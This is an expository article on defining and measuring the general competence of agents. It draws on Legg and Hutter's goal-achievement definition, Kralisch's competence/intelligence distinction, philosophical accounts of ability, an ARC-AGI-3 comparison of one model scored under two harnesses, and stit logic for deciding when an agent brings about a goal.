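# General competence of agents: defining it as goal achievement across environments and measuring it absolutely or comparatively

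## What general competence means and what a definition must settle

General competence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a company or a chess program. The idea belongs to the theory of agents, where philosophy, computer science and psychology overlap. People use the idea whenever they call one person, animal or machine more capable overall than another.

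*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 29 April 2024 by Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher with a background in cognitive science, defines competence as the ability to achieve goals in an environment. General competence is the same ability across a wide range of environments, which Kralisch introduces to make the notion less dependent on any particular one. He adds that either kind can be absolute or comparative. An absolute measure scores an agent without reference to how others perform, such as a runner's time, while a comparative measure shows how the agent stands relative to others, such as the runner's finishing place.

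Kralisch published the post as one of a batch of drafts, and it contains no formula. Most of the words in his definition ("ability", "goals", "wide range") still need precise meanings before anyone can use the definition to judge a particular agent.

### Where the wording comes from

Kralisch took the wording from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had offered it as a definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. Intelligence was commonly described as a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, as related to success at some goal, and as dependent on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarized these features in the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's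 ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The same sentence appears in their earlier technical report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

Some entries in the collection come close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The computer scientist David Fogel wrote of adaptive behaviour that meets goals in a range of environments, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel of achieving complex goals in complex environments. Others fit less well. For the psychologist Edwin Boring, intelligence was whatever intelligence tests measure, and for Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet test, it was the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The agreement that Legg and Hutter report comes partly from which definitions they selected. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the long paper that turns their definition into a formula for a single score, starts from ten definitions that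 they say share a perspective. In the collection, they also accept that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

This matters less for competence than for intelligence. Kralisch thinks the sentence describes general competence better than intelligence, since what an agent achieves depends on its body and equipment as well as its thinking. If so, the sentence need not match what psychologists mean by intelligence. The sentence also helps by naming no mental capacity. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning, planning and learning as possible causes of success and leave room for others that humans may lack.

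*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still quotes this wording as the leading example of a definition that locates intelligence in the relationship between an agent and its environment.

### Agents, environments and goals

Legg and Hutter describe every case, from a board game to a life in the world, as an exchange of signals between an agent and its environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends perceptions. Each perception consists of an observation, which is what the agent senses, and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The two take turns, starting with the environment, so the record of the exchange (the history) runs observation, reward, action, observation, reward, action and so on.

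A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action from its history so far. It may specify a single action or give probabilities for several. Legg and Hutter allow anything to produce the policy, including a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. In their mathematics the agent is its policy, so two different mechanisms that respond alike to every history count as the same agent. They describe the environment similarly, by the probability of each next observation and reward given the history. An environment can be as large as a world or, as Legg and Hutter note in the 2006 report, as small as a game of tic-tac-toe.

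Kralisch pays more attention to the interface between the agent and the environment, which consists of the agent's sensors and its means of action. What an agent can change through its interface depends on the situation, such as where it is standing and how tall it is. He imagines an extreme case in which the interface gives the agent direct control over every part of the environment, so that it can copy the state it wants into the environment. Such an agent would be as competent as possible in that environment without perceiving anything.

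An agent without a goal might still have abilities, but, as Legg and Hutter point out, nobody could observe them. If the goal is built in, the agent has only that one. If someone must explain the goal in words, the method excludes every animal and any machine without language. Legg and Hutter instead use a reward signal, which works like treats in training a dog. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes. But the reward can depend on anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so in a broader sense the tester can choose the goal freely. The drawback, familiar from tests on animals, is that a low score alone does not show whether the agent cannot do the task or has not yet worked out what the task is.

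Kralisch defines achieving a goal as bringing the environment into one of a chosen subset of its possible states, the goal states. A reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else picks out the same successes. But rewards can also come in degrees. One of Legg and Hutter's examples gives a reward of 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot, so anyone listing the goal states must first decide whether hot is good enough.

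Kralisch adds that people usually have in mind states that would not have come about anyway. The agent has to push events off the "default causal trajectory", his term for what would happen, or how likely each outcome would be, without the agent's active contribution. A thought experiment in *Universal Intelligence* gives one reason this matters. Suppose a very complex environment always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including doing nothing, so a perfect score is no evidence of competence.

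### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a small game. In each round, someone tosses two new 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will show heads: 0, 1 or 2. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the environment is whatever produces and tosses the coins and pays out the winnings. The observation is how the coins have landed, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.

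With fair coins, the chance of no heads is 1/4, of one head 1/2 and of two heads 1/4. The best policy is to guess one every time, and it wins half the rounds. A player who picks among the three guesses at random, with equal chances, wins

(1/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/4) = 1/3

of them. The default in this game depends on what one takes the absence of an active contribution to be. A player who makes no guess presumably wins nothing, and against that default the policy of always guessing one adds 50 percentage points. If the default is a random guess, the same policy adds about 17.

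The goal in this game is part of the environment, because the environment includes the payout rule. If the game used the same fair coins but paid out for wrong guesses, always guessing one would still win half the rounds, but always guessing zero would win three quarters. Legg and Hutter count that as a different environment, though they concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and assigns the reward. Kralisch's wording, which refers to goal states, already separates the goal from the environment.

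Legg and Hutter remark that the best guess may change if the coins are biased. Let p be the chance that each coin shows heads. The chance of two heads is p², and the chance of exactly one is 2p(1 − p), so two is the best guess when p is above 2/3. Similarly, zero is the best guess when p is below 1/3. The table gives the share of rounds that each of five policies wins with fair coins and with two kinds of biased coins. The last policy tallies all the coins so far and guesses two while more than two thirds of them have been heads, zero while fewer than one third have, and one otherwise.

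| Policy | Fair coins | Heads 80% of the time | Heads 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 25% | 4% | 64% |
| Always guess 1 | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Always guess 2 | 25% | 64% | 4% |
| Guess at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Keep a tally (long run) | 50% | 64% | 64% |

Over enough rounds with only fair coins, the player who always guesses one and the player who keeps a tally would look the same to a tester. Over a short run, the player who always guesses one would tend to look better. The first two coins both come up heads a quarter of the time, and the tally player, having seen 100% heads, then guesses two, which has only a 25% chance of winning the next round. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in their 2006 report that an agent that does well across many environments may not be the best possible in any specific one, particularly before it has had time to learn.

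When the coins are changed to land heads 80% of the time, the player who keeps a tally eventually wins 64% of rounds, while the fixed policy falls to 32%, slightly below random guessing. Random guessing wins a third of the time whatever the bias, because the chances of the three outcomes always add up to one. The best policy for fair coins therefore does worse than chance in a similar environment, and this can't be predicted from its fair-coin score.

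Even the tally is only slightly general. All three columns belong to the same game, with the same three guesses and the same payment rule, and a policy that counts heads is no use at tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. If the rules changed, they write, former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They give this as an illustration and report no test, but it is hard to dispute for a machine built for one game.

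A reader's comment under Kralisch's post suggests treating generality and competence as two dimensions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is very strong but very narrow. The commenter argues that animals are less intelligent than humans but already highly general, since they move about in the physical world and learn as they go. Even if that is wrong about animals, an agent can be high on one dimension and low on the other. A judgment of general competence must therefore consider both how well an agent performs and across how wide a range of environments.

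### Five choices

Kralisch's definition allows many different verdicts on the same agents, and reaching a verdict requires five choices.

1. The agent: one must decide what belongs to it and what belongs to its environment, for example whether a coin player's written tally of past tosses is part of the player.
2. The goal states and the default: one must say which states count as success, and what would have happened without the agent's active contribution.
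3. The score in one environment: one must turn what the agent brings about there into a measure of success, such as the share of rounds won or the average reward.
4. The range of environments and their weights: one must say which environments count and how much each of them matters, since the policy of always guessing one beats random guessing with fair coins and loses to it with either kind of biased coin.
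5. The kind of measure: one must choose between an absolute score and a comparative one such as IQ, which, as Legg and Hutter observe, always places a person relative to some larger group.

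## Deciding what belongs to the agent: ability, body, resources and learning

Competence is an ability, and an agent can have an ability without using it. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, in one sense of "can". A record of what she has played is evidence of her ability, but it could mislead, for example if she has never had access to a good piano. We therefore need an account of what it means to be able to do something before we decide what belongs to an agent and what belongs to its environment.

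### Accounts of ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010, revised April 2025) treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Many philosophers have looked for a condition that holds exactly when an agent has an ability.

The most prominent account of ability is the conditional analysis, on which an agent can do something if it would do it if it tried. This gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. For example, it implies that a person can stand up, because they would if they tried, but can't fly by flapping their arms, because they would stay on the ground.

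In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case in which the condition holds but the ability is missing. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets, and he has a pathological aversion to the small red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take a red one, he would take it. But the aversion stops him from choosing to, so he cannot take one. The analysis can also fail when the ability is present but the condition is false. A good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. But one miss hardly shows she was unable to make such a putt.

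Another account treats ability as a restricted kind of possibility. An agent can do something if it does so in at least one possible situation that shares certain facts with the actual one. Which facts matter depends on the question. If someone has stolen Jane's bicycle, she can still ride a bicycle given the facts about her body, but she cannot ride her own given the theft.

This account works better than the conditional analysis for agents who cannot try. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) considers a patient in a coma. The patient's arm stays down in every situation in which the coma continues, so on this account the patient is unable to raise it. The conditional analysis is instead based on situations in which the patient tries to raise the arm. The patient is awake in those situations, so the analysis wrongly implies that the comatose patient has the ability.

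Luck is a harder problem for the possibility account. Anthony Kenny pointed out in 1975 that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime. That one hit proves that hitting the bull was possible, but the player still lacks the ability to do it.

Kenny's other example uses a pack of cards, which we can imagine lying face down. On request, he can pick out a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red card specifically, or a black one. On the possibility account, his ability to pick a card that is red or black means that he does so in some situation. The card he picks there is either red or black, so the account implies that he is able to pick a red card or that he is able to pick a black one, when in fact he has neither ability. Some philosophers have responded by requiring success across a set of nearby situations.

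Jaster requires success in a large enough share of situations, and counts only those in which the agent intends to succeed. She calls this share the modal success rate:

modal success rate = (relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do A)

An agent is able to do A if its modal success rate at A is high enough. This rate differs from the agent's track record, which is the share of its actual attempts that succeeded. Suppose a beginner at darts would hit the bull in 2% of the relevant situations in which she aims at it, and she happens to hit it with her first throw. Her track record is then 100%, but her modal success rate is still 2%.

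The same ratio explains the card example. A person who intends to pick a red card, or a black one, succeeds half the time, while a person who intends to pick a card of either colour always succeeds. If an ability requires a success rate of, say, 90%, the person has only the ability to pick a card of either colour, as Kenny thought. If 50% were enough, the person would have all three abilities. Jaster accepts that the required rate varies with the context in which people talk about an ability.

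Jaster's account is useful for measuring competence because it allows abilities to come in degrees. In one of her examples, a meteorologist who predicts the weather correctly nine times out of ten is better at it than a colleague who is right half the time. But the account requires deciding which situations are relevant, and Jaster notes that a full version must also weight them. The choice of situations matters in Lehrer's case, because if every relevant situation includes the aversion, the agent never intends to take a red sweet and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. Jaster adds a requirement to deal with such cases.

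### Temporary obstacles

The golfer's missed putt suggests that "able" has more than one meaning. Philosophers commonly distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, since nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from the nearest court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one. Jaster notes that writers on the subject often count a broken leg, as well as a missing racquet, as a reason why someone lacks a specific ability.

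A general ability requires some reliability. In an example from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally manages it when she tries, not just that she once did it by a fluke. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple from intentional abilities. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. Philosophers dispute how much control it requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a recent objection to the idea that any sense of ability requires control.

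The word "general" means something different in "general competence" than in "general ability". The absent tennis player's general ability is an ability to do one thing, and it may be fragile, for example if she can serve only in light wind, on a well-kept court and without distractions. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls an ability local if the agent can exercise it in only a narrow range of circumstances, and global if the range is wide. General competence is closer to a large collection of global abilities.

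A test usually supplies the racquet and the court, so it directly shows only what the agent can do under those conditions. The tester has to infer what the agent could do elsewhere.

### Ability and willingness

An agent that fails may have been unable to succeed, or it may not have tried. If one student attempts half of the problems in an exam and solves 90% of those, and another attempts all of them and solves 45%, both solve 45% of the exam. On Jaster's account, the first student is probably much more able, but the total score does not show this.

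A comment under *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* raises the case of weakness of will. The commenter starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The commenter argues that someone who knows what would serve their goals but fails to act on it is instrumentally irrational, yet could still be highly intelligent. Kralisch replies that instrumental rationality is narrower than what he means by competence, and closer to "cognitive competence".

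Whether weakness of will also reduces competence depends on what counts as trying. If the person can't bring themselves to start, the case resembles that of the man who cannot choose a red sweet, which Lehrer used to argue that psychological obstacles can remove an ability just as physical ones can. If they could start but prefer not to, they still have the ability. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the person will achieve this year, but it matters a great deal to an employer considering whether a deadline or a bonus would help.

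adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, a post on LessWrong, tries to measure trying separately from success. AlphaGo plays Go well, but it consistently loses to the stronger program AlphaZero. It would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo stops aiming to win whenever it meets AlphaZero. The post proposes a quantity called focus, which indicates how far a system's actions fit with aiming at a given goal:

1. Define the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others.
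2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it) can produce for that reward, including the poor ones from partway through training.
3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this collection, for example by counting the states in which the system acts differently. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

An example in a comment by Michele Campolo shows that an agent can be almost perfectly focused on a goal and still never reach it. In a row of 1,000 states, an agent can always either move on to the next state or go back to the start. One agent has learned to reach state 500, and another has learned to reach state 501. Their policies differ only at state 500, where the first agent goes back and the second moves on. Measured by the number of differing actions, the first agent is therefore only one state out of 1,000 away from perfect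 focus on state 501, even though it never reaches that state.

Focus is unfinished as a measure. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, every policy belongs to the collection and every system has the greatest possible focus, so the definition needs a minimum amount of training. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the proposed minimum, enough training to cover every state, is too strict. A person who wants sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out bitter would count as less focused, because a fully trained policy would already account for the fruit's bitterness. adamShimi accepted that reinforcement learning may be the wrong basis for the measure, but still expected that a better one exists.

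Another commenter divides trying into how well an agent searches for a plan and how long it searches. A good searcher may spend little time on the search, while a bad one may search long enough to find the right answer. A test with a fixed time limit would favour the good searcher, but a test without one might rank the two equally.

### Legs and companies

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which an agent has because of its internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates of an agent have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. Using this distinction requires deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

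Kralisch gives the example of an agent that loses its legs but keeps all its cognitive capabilities. It can now achieve far fewer goals in many environments, but he thinks it would be wrong to call it less intelligent. Competence depends on factors such as the agent's sensors, means of action, processing speed and data storage, and he would study each of these separately from intelligence.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is only its policy, so the legs it controls are part of the environment. Losing them changes the environment but not the agent, whose intelligence stays the same. Their sentence about achieving goals, read in the ordinary way, implies instead that the agent has become less intelligent. Kralisch's objection therefore applies much more to the sentence than to the formula.

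Counting only the mind as part of the agent also leaves some cases unsettled. In an online discussion of how to measure an agent's influence on events, one participant proposed counting only the signals that leave the brain, so that nerve damage in a person's arm would not lower their score. Another participant pointed out that a person paralysed by brain damage would get a lower score, although neither person can raise an arm. The proposer accepted this because the measure should separate a person's mind from their freedom of action. A man in a prison cell, for example, is no less intelligent than he would be outside it. Kralisch also finds it hard to separate cognitive from non-cognitive competence systematically, because an agent's body also carries out its thinking.

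Kralisch's other example is companies, which some people argue are already superintelligent and therefore a useful model for thinking about how to control superintelligent AI. He agrees that a company can be more competent than an individual in many areas, but says one has to account for its very different interface with the world before attributing the difference mostly to intelligence. A delivery firm with a thousand drivers can be in a thousand places at once, even if none of its staff plans routes better than a lone courier. But companies also employ specialists who check one another's work, which may well be a cognitive advantage, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better thinking.

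Kralisch hopes that dividing competence into factors will allow precise predictions, such as what would happen if an agent's processing speed doubled and nothing else changed. However, the factors interact. He notes that an agent with less control over its surroundings may need a cleverer way to reach its goal, and that using extra hardware takes intelligence. Suppose a robot finds its way out of 20% of mazes. Better cameras or better planning software alone would raise this to 30%, while both together would raise it to 80%. The cameras therefore add 10 percentage points with the old software and 50 with the new. We can say how much each change adds in given conditions, but there is no single answer to how much of the robot's competence comes from its cameras and how much from its planning.

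### Stored responses, models and learning

Within the mind, Kralisch makes a further division. He describes cognition as the translation of observations into actions, and he distinguishes three levels:

1. Stored responses, which connect an observation directly to an action, as in a lookup table.
2. Models, which take in observations, and perhaps memories and current preferences, and compute an action from them.
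3. The process that creates and updates the models, mainly by reducing errors in their predictions.

He calls the models "understanding" and the process of updating them "intelligence". For readers who know the psychological terms, he suggests "crystallized" and "fluid" intelligence instead. An agent's competence through a given interface depends mostly on its models, and intelligence contributes indirectly by improving them. If the models already suit the environment and nothing unusual happens, intelligence makes no difference to what the agent achieves. It matters when, for instance, the agent goes blind in one eye and has to adjust.

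The Two Coins Game shows why the updating process is hard to observe. The player who always guesses one has a stored response, and this player's long-run results differ from those of the player who keeps a tally only if the coins change. Kralisch likewise holds that behaviour reveals the updating process only in novel circumstances. The levels also overlap, since one can describe the tally player either as following a fixed rule that takes a memory as input or as updating a model of the coins. Kralisch concedes that the updating process is usually just a special kind of model, whose output is a change to the agent's own cognition. He adds that a large language model can do limited learning after training, because the text it produces becomes part of the input for its later outputs.

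A reader objects to Kralisch's use of "intelligence" for the updating process, since people use the word for any cognitive capacity. The reader gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit from a tree too thorny to climb, and who works out that a long branch from another tree would knock the fruit down. The reader argues that people probably use "intelligence" most often for solving problems like this, so Kralisch should connect it with his third level. Kralisch replies that the hunter-gatherer may not need to learn anything, because someone who already understands how to knock loose objects down can combine existing models into a new solution. This reply strengthens the objection, because it places a standard example of intelligence outside the level that Kralisch calls intelligence. He agrees that he should probably avoid the word until he finds a better one.

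The commenter who raised weakness of will suggests a different name, epistemic rationality, meaning the ability to form accurate beliefs from experience. A system could observe the world and understand it very well without being able or wanting to change anything. Kralisch says this matches his third level well. Such a system would be highly intelligent in his sense but have no competence.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, makes a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) between skill at a task and how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can raise a program's skill at a single task almost as far as they like by building in knowledge or giving it more practice, so high skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for how much the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Unlike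 Kralisch, who asks which part of the agent does the learning, Chollet asks how much the agent learns from a given amount of experience.

Learning efficiency matters for general competence to the extent that the agent has to learn while it is being judged. Suppose two players guess how many of two coins will land heads, and each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Both players start by always guessing one, which wins 32% of rounds, and later switch to always guessing two, which wins 64%. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who switches after 20 wins about 63% of the time, and a player who switches after 500 wins 48%. If the tester starts counting only after round 500, both win 64%. Counting only the later rounds is right for choosing a player for a game that both have practised, but it leaves out how quickly each player learns, which is most of what matters in an unfamiliar game.

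### Money and power

Resources also raise the question of what belongs to the agent. In an online discussion of Legg and Hutter's definition, one participant objected that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without affecting what people would call intelligence. Another replied that the money is part of the state of the world. Legg and Hutter's mathematics also treats the money as part of the environment, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions to each environment.

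The objector answered that the definition refers to a wide range of environments, not all of them. A billion US dollars would not have helped before about 1700, but it would have helped almost anyone, in any country and any job, from 1900 to 2020. Many things that people count as part of intelligence are useful less often, such as knowing when each US president was born and died. The objector also thought that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person about as much as intelligence does. The reply was that an algorithm can't be physically strong, so in this model strength has to be part of the environment. By the end, the objector accepted that the definition works under the assumptions of Legg and Hutter's longer paper, and complained only that their collection of definitions leaves those assumptions out.

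The objector is right about the sentence, and the other participant is right about the formula. Their exchange also suggests a test: something belongs to an agent if the agent takes it along from one environment to the next. The result depends on which environments are included. A fortune carries over about as reliably as a good memory if they are all twentieth-century cities, but less reliably if they also include ancient Rome and a game of chess.

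The participant who defended the formula also distinguished intelligence from power, which is the ability to achieve many different goals in one fixed environment. The table gives invented figures for two people, each with ten goals, such as finding a missing relative or getting a law changed.

| | Starting with $1,000 | Starting with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 3 of 10 goals | 8 of 10 goals |
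| Careless planner | 2 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The careful planner achieves more goals than the careless one when both start with the same amount of money, whether a thousand dollars or a billion. But a careless planner with a billion dollars achieves twice as many goals as a careful planner with a thousand. A comparison of their power should let each keep their own money, while a comparison of their planning ability should give both the same amount.

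### One model with two scores

One measured case of how much the interface can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests AI systems on unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

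A language model cannot play a game by itself. It needs a harness, software that gives the model the state of the game, sends its actions back to the game and determines what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

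Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at each setting, where "xhigh" is between high and max.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
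| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness changed the score by at least 35 points at every reasoning setting. Across those settings, scores varied by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so any estimate of how much extra reasoning helps Astra depends on the harness. Higher spending does not explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

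In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. With its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that such changes raise scores.

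The two scores describe one agent with two interfaces if the agent is the model alone, but two agents if it is the model together with its harness. The comparison with legs is limited because a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move affects its memory, which the model needs to learn the rules of a new game. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. On this view, poor notes are the model's own failing, but the people who took the test did not lose their train of thought between moves.

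ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but far from a perfect score.

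ARC Prize also had Astra play in a harness that let it write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for each game. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

### What to hold fixed

Where to draw the boundary depends on what one wants to find out. For each of several common questions, the table lists what to keep the same and what to change.

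| Question | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| What will this agent achieve in its present situation? | Its body, resources and willingness, as they are | Chance events |
| Which of two agents makes better choices? | The interface, resources, goal and time allowed | The policy |
| Which of two agents learns better? | Prior knowledge and the amount of practice | The environment, which must be new to both |
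| How much would a tool or a treatment help? | The agent, its resources and its goal | The interface |
| How much power does this agent have? | The agent and its starting situation | The goals |
| How generally competent is this agent? | The agent and whatever it takes along | The environments and the goals |

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Two people never start with exactly the same knowledge, and a tester can encourage effort but can't guarantee it. People also need time to get used to a new interface. Someone with new artificial legs will probably walk worse on the first day than after a month of practice, so testers have to state how much practice a trial allows. A trial with no practice measures the legs together with the habits the person formed without them, while a trial that allows a month of practice also measures how quickly the person learns.

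## Choosing goal states and the default course of events

Once we have decided what belongs to an agent, we can ask which states of its environment count as success. Kralisch notes in *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* that these are usually states that would not occur by default. If the goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow, a stone does as well as any agent, so we learn nothing about ability from reaching the goal.

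We also have to choose the goal before we see the result. Otherwise, someone can claim that a system was aiming for exactly the outcome it produced, and every system would count as successful. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases for a definition of optimization, which roughly means steering the world towards particular states.

### Acting on the default course

An agent can change the default course of events only through its interface, and how much it needs to perceive depends on how much the interface lets it control. At the extreme, Kralisch's agent with complete control needs no perception.

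An agent without complete control over its environment needs to know what the environment is already doing, because its actions add to that. Suppose the goal is a room at 20°C. Someone who could set the air temperature directly would not need a thermometer, since the room would end up at 20°C whatever its starting temperature. But someone whose heater warms the room by 5 degrees has to know that the room is at 15°C before switching it on. Kralisch says that an agent also learns through perception which parts of the environment it can change, and how. If its interface is weak enough, the agent may be unable to reach the goal however much it knows.

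### Seeing to it that

Philosophers of action have made the idea of an active role precise. In *The deliberative stit*, Horty and Belnap (1995) study a logical operator for "sees to it that", abbreviated "stit". In this logic, time branches towards the future. A moment is a point from which several futures may be open, and a history is one complete course of events. Each choice available to an agent at a moment is a set of histories, and making that choice rules out every history outside the set. The agent usually can't select a single history, because the weather and other agents also affect what happens.

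An agent sees to it that A, in the deliberative sense, if two conditions hold:

1. A is true in every history through that moment that is compatible with the agent's choice.
2. A is false in at least one other history through that moment.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, express this as an equivalence:

[i dstit: A] ↔ [i]A ∧ ¬□A

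Here [i]A means that the present choice of agent i guarantees A, and □A means that A is settled, or true in every history through the present moment. A simpler operator, the Chellas stit, requires only [i]A. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the day of the week as an example of a settled fact. No agent's choice on a Tuesday can make it another day, so every agent sees to it that it is Tuesday under the Chellas stit, but no agent does under the deliberative stit.

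The table applies the deliberative stit to a person who switches on a heater at six in the evening. The result in question is a warm room at midnight, and the night may be mild or cold.

| Season | Heater on, either kind of night | Heater off, mild night | Heater off, cold night | Does the person see to it that the room is warm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | Warm | Cold | Cold | Yes |
| Spring | Warm | Warm | Cold | Yes |
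| Summer | Warm | Warm | Warm | No |

In summer, the room will be warm whatever the person does. The spring case is less intuitive. If the night turns out mild, the room would have been warm without the heater, yet the person still sees to it that the room is warm, because the room could have been cold. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cold night is enough to meet this condition. The other condition requires a guarantee, so a heater that breaks down one night in a thousand does not meet it.

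Neither condition depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the seventh card in Kenny's face-down pack is red. Taking it guarantees a red card, and it was not already settled that the person would take a red one. So a person who takes the seventh card sees to it that they take a red card, even though they only guessed. We can use the operator to identify what a choice brought about, but to find out whether the person has an ability, we would have to shuffle the pack and see how often they succeed.

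The requirement that things could have gone otherwise is still in use. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) applies it to obligations. The paper distinguishes obligations that could go unfulfilled for any reason from those that the agent's own behaviour could violate. In the deliberative stit, the two possibilities coincide. The agent's actual choice guarantees the result, so any history in which the result fails must belong to a different choice available to the same agent.

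### A heated room in winter

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C through a winter night while it is −10°C outside. The room is at 20°C at both midnight and eight in the morning, so comparing the two readings shows no change.

Without heating, however, the room would cool. If the temperature difference between the room and the air outside halved every four hours, it would fall from 30 degrees at midnight to 15 at four o'clock and 7.5 at eight, when the room would be at −2.5°C. The thermostat and its heater have kept the room 22.5 degrees warmer than it would have been.

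The default must therefore be counterfactual, and it may be very different from the agent's starting state. A goalkeeper who keeps the score at nil–nil also leaves the scoreboard unchanged, but the other team might have scored without the goalkeeper's saves.

Whether a goal is non-default also depends on when it has to hold. If the goal is only for the room to be above freezing, it is met without heating at four o'clock, when the room is at 5°C, but not at eight.

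### Goals that someone else would have reached

Now suppose that two people, Ann and Ben, share the room, and each has a heater that can keep the room warm on its own. Both switch their heaters on. Without Ann the room would still be warm, so she seems to have contributed nothing, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. But if neither had contributed anything, the room would be freezing.

Under the deliberative stit, Ann and Ben both get credit, because each person's choice guarantees a warm room and the room would have become cold if both had left their heaters off. This result depends on Balbiani and colleagues' requirement that every combination of the agents' simultaneous choices be possible in the models. Ann's choice therefore cannot remove any of Ben's options, and there is always a history in which neither of them turns on a heater.

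The case changes if Ben waits and switches his heater on only when Ann has not switched on hers. As long as he could still decide against it, it is not settled when Ann chooses that the room will be warm, so she sees to it that the room is warm. If we replace Ben with an automatic heater that always starts when the room cools, it is settled that the room will be warm, and Ann no longer sees to it. Ben may be just as reliable as the machine, so the verdict depends on whether we model the backup as an agent or as part of the environment.

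If the question is how much difference Ann made that night, the default should include the backup, whether it is a person or a machine. Her competence at heating a room does not disappear when Ben moves in, but a room with a reliable backup is a bad place to test it. The tester should take Ben's heater away or choose a goal that he would not have achieved.

### Candidate defaults

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the default to be what we expect if the agent doesn't act, what we expect if it takes some default action, or the situation before it acts. The default could also be what would happen if the agent acted at random or were absent.

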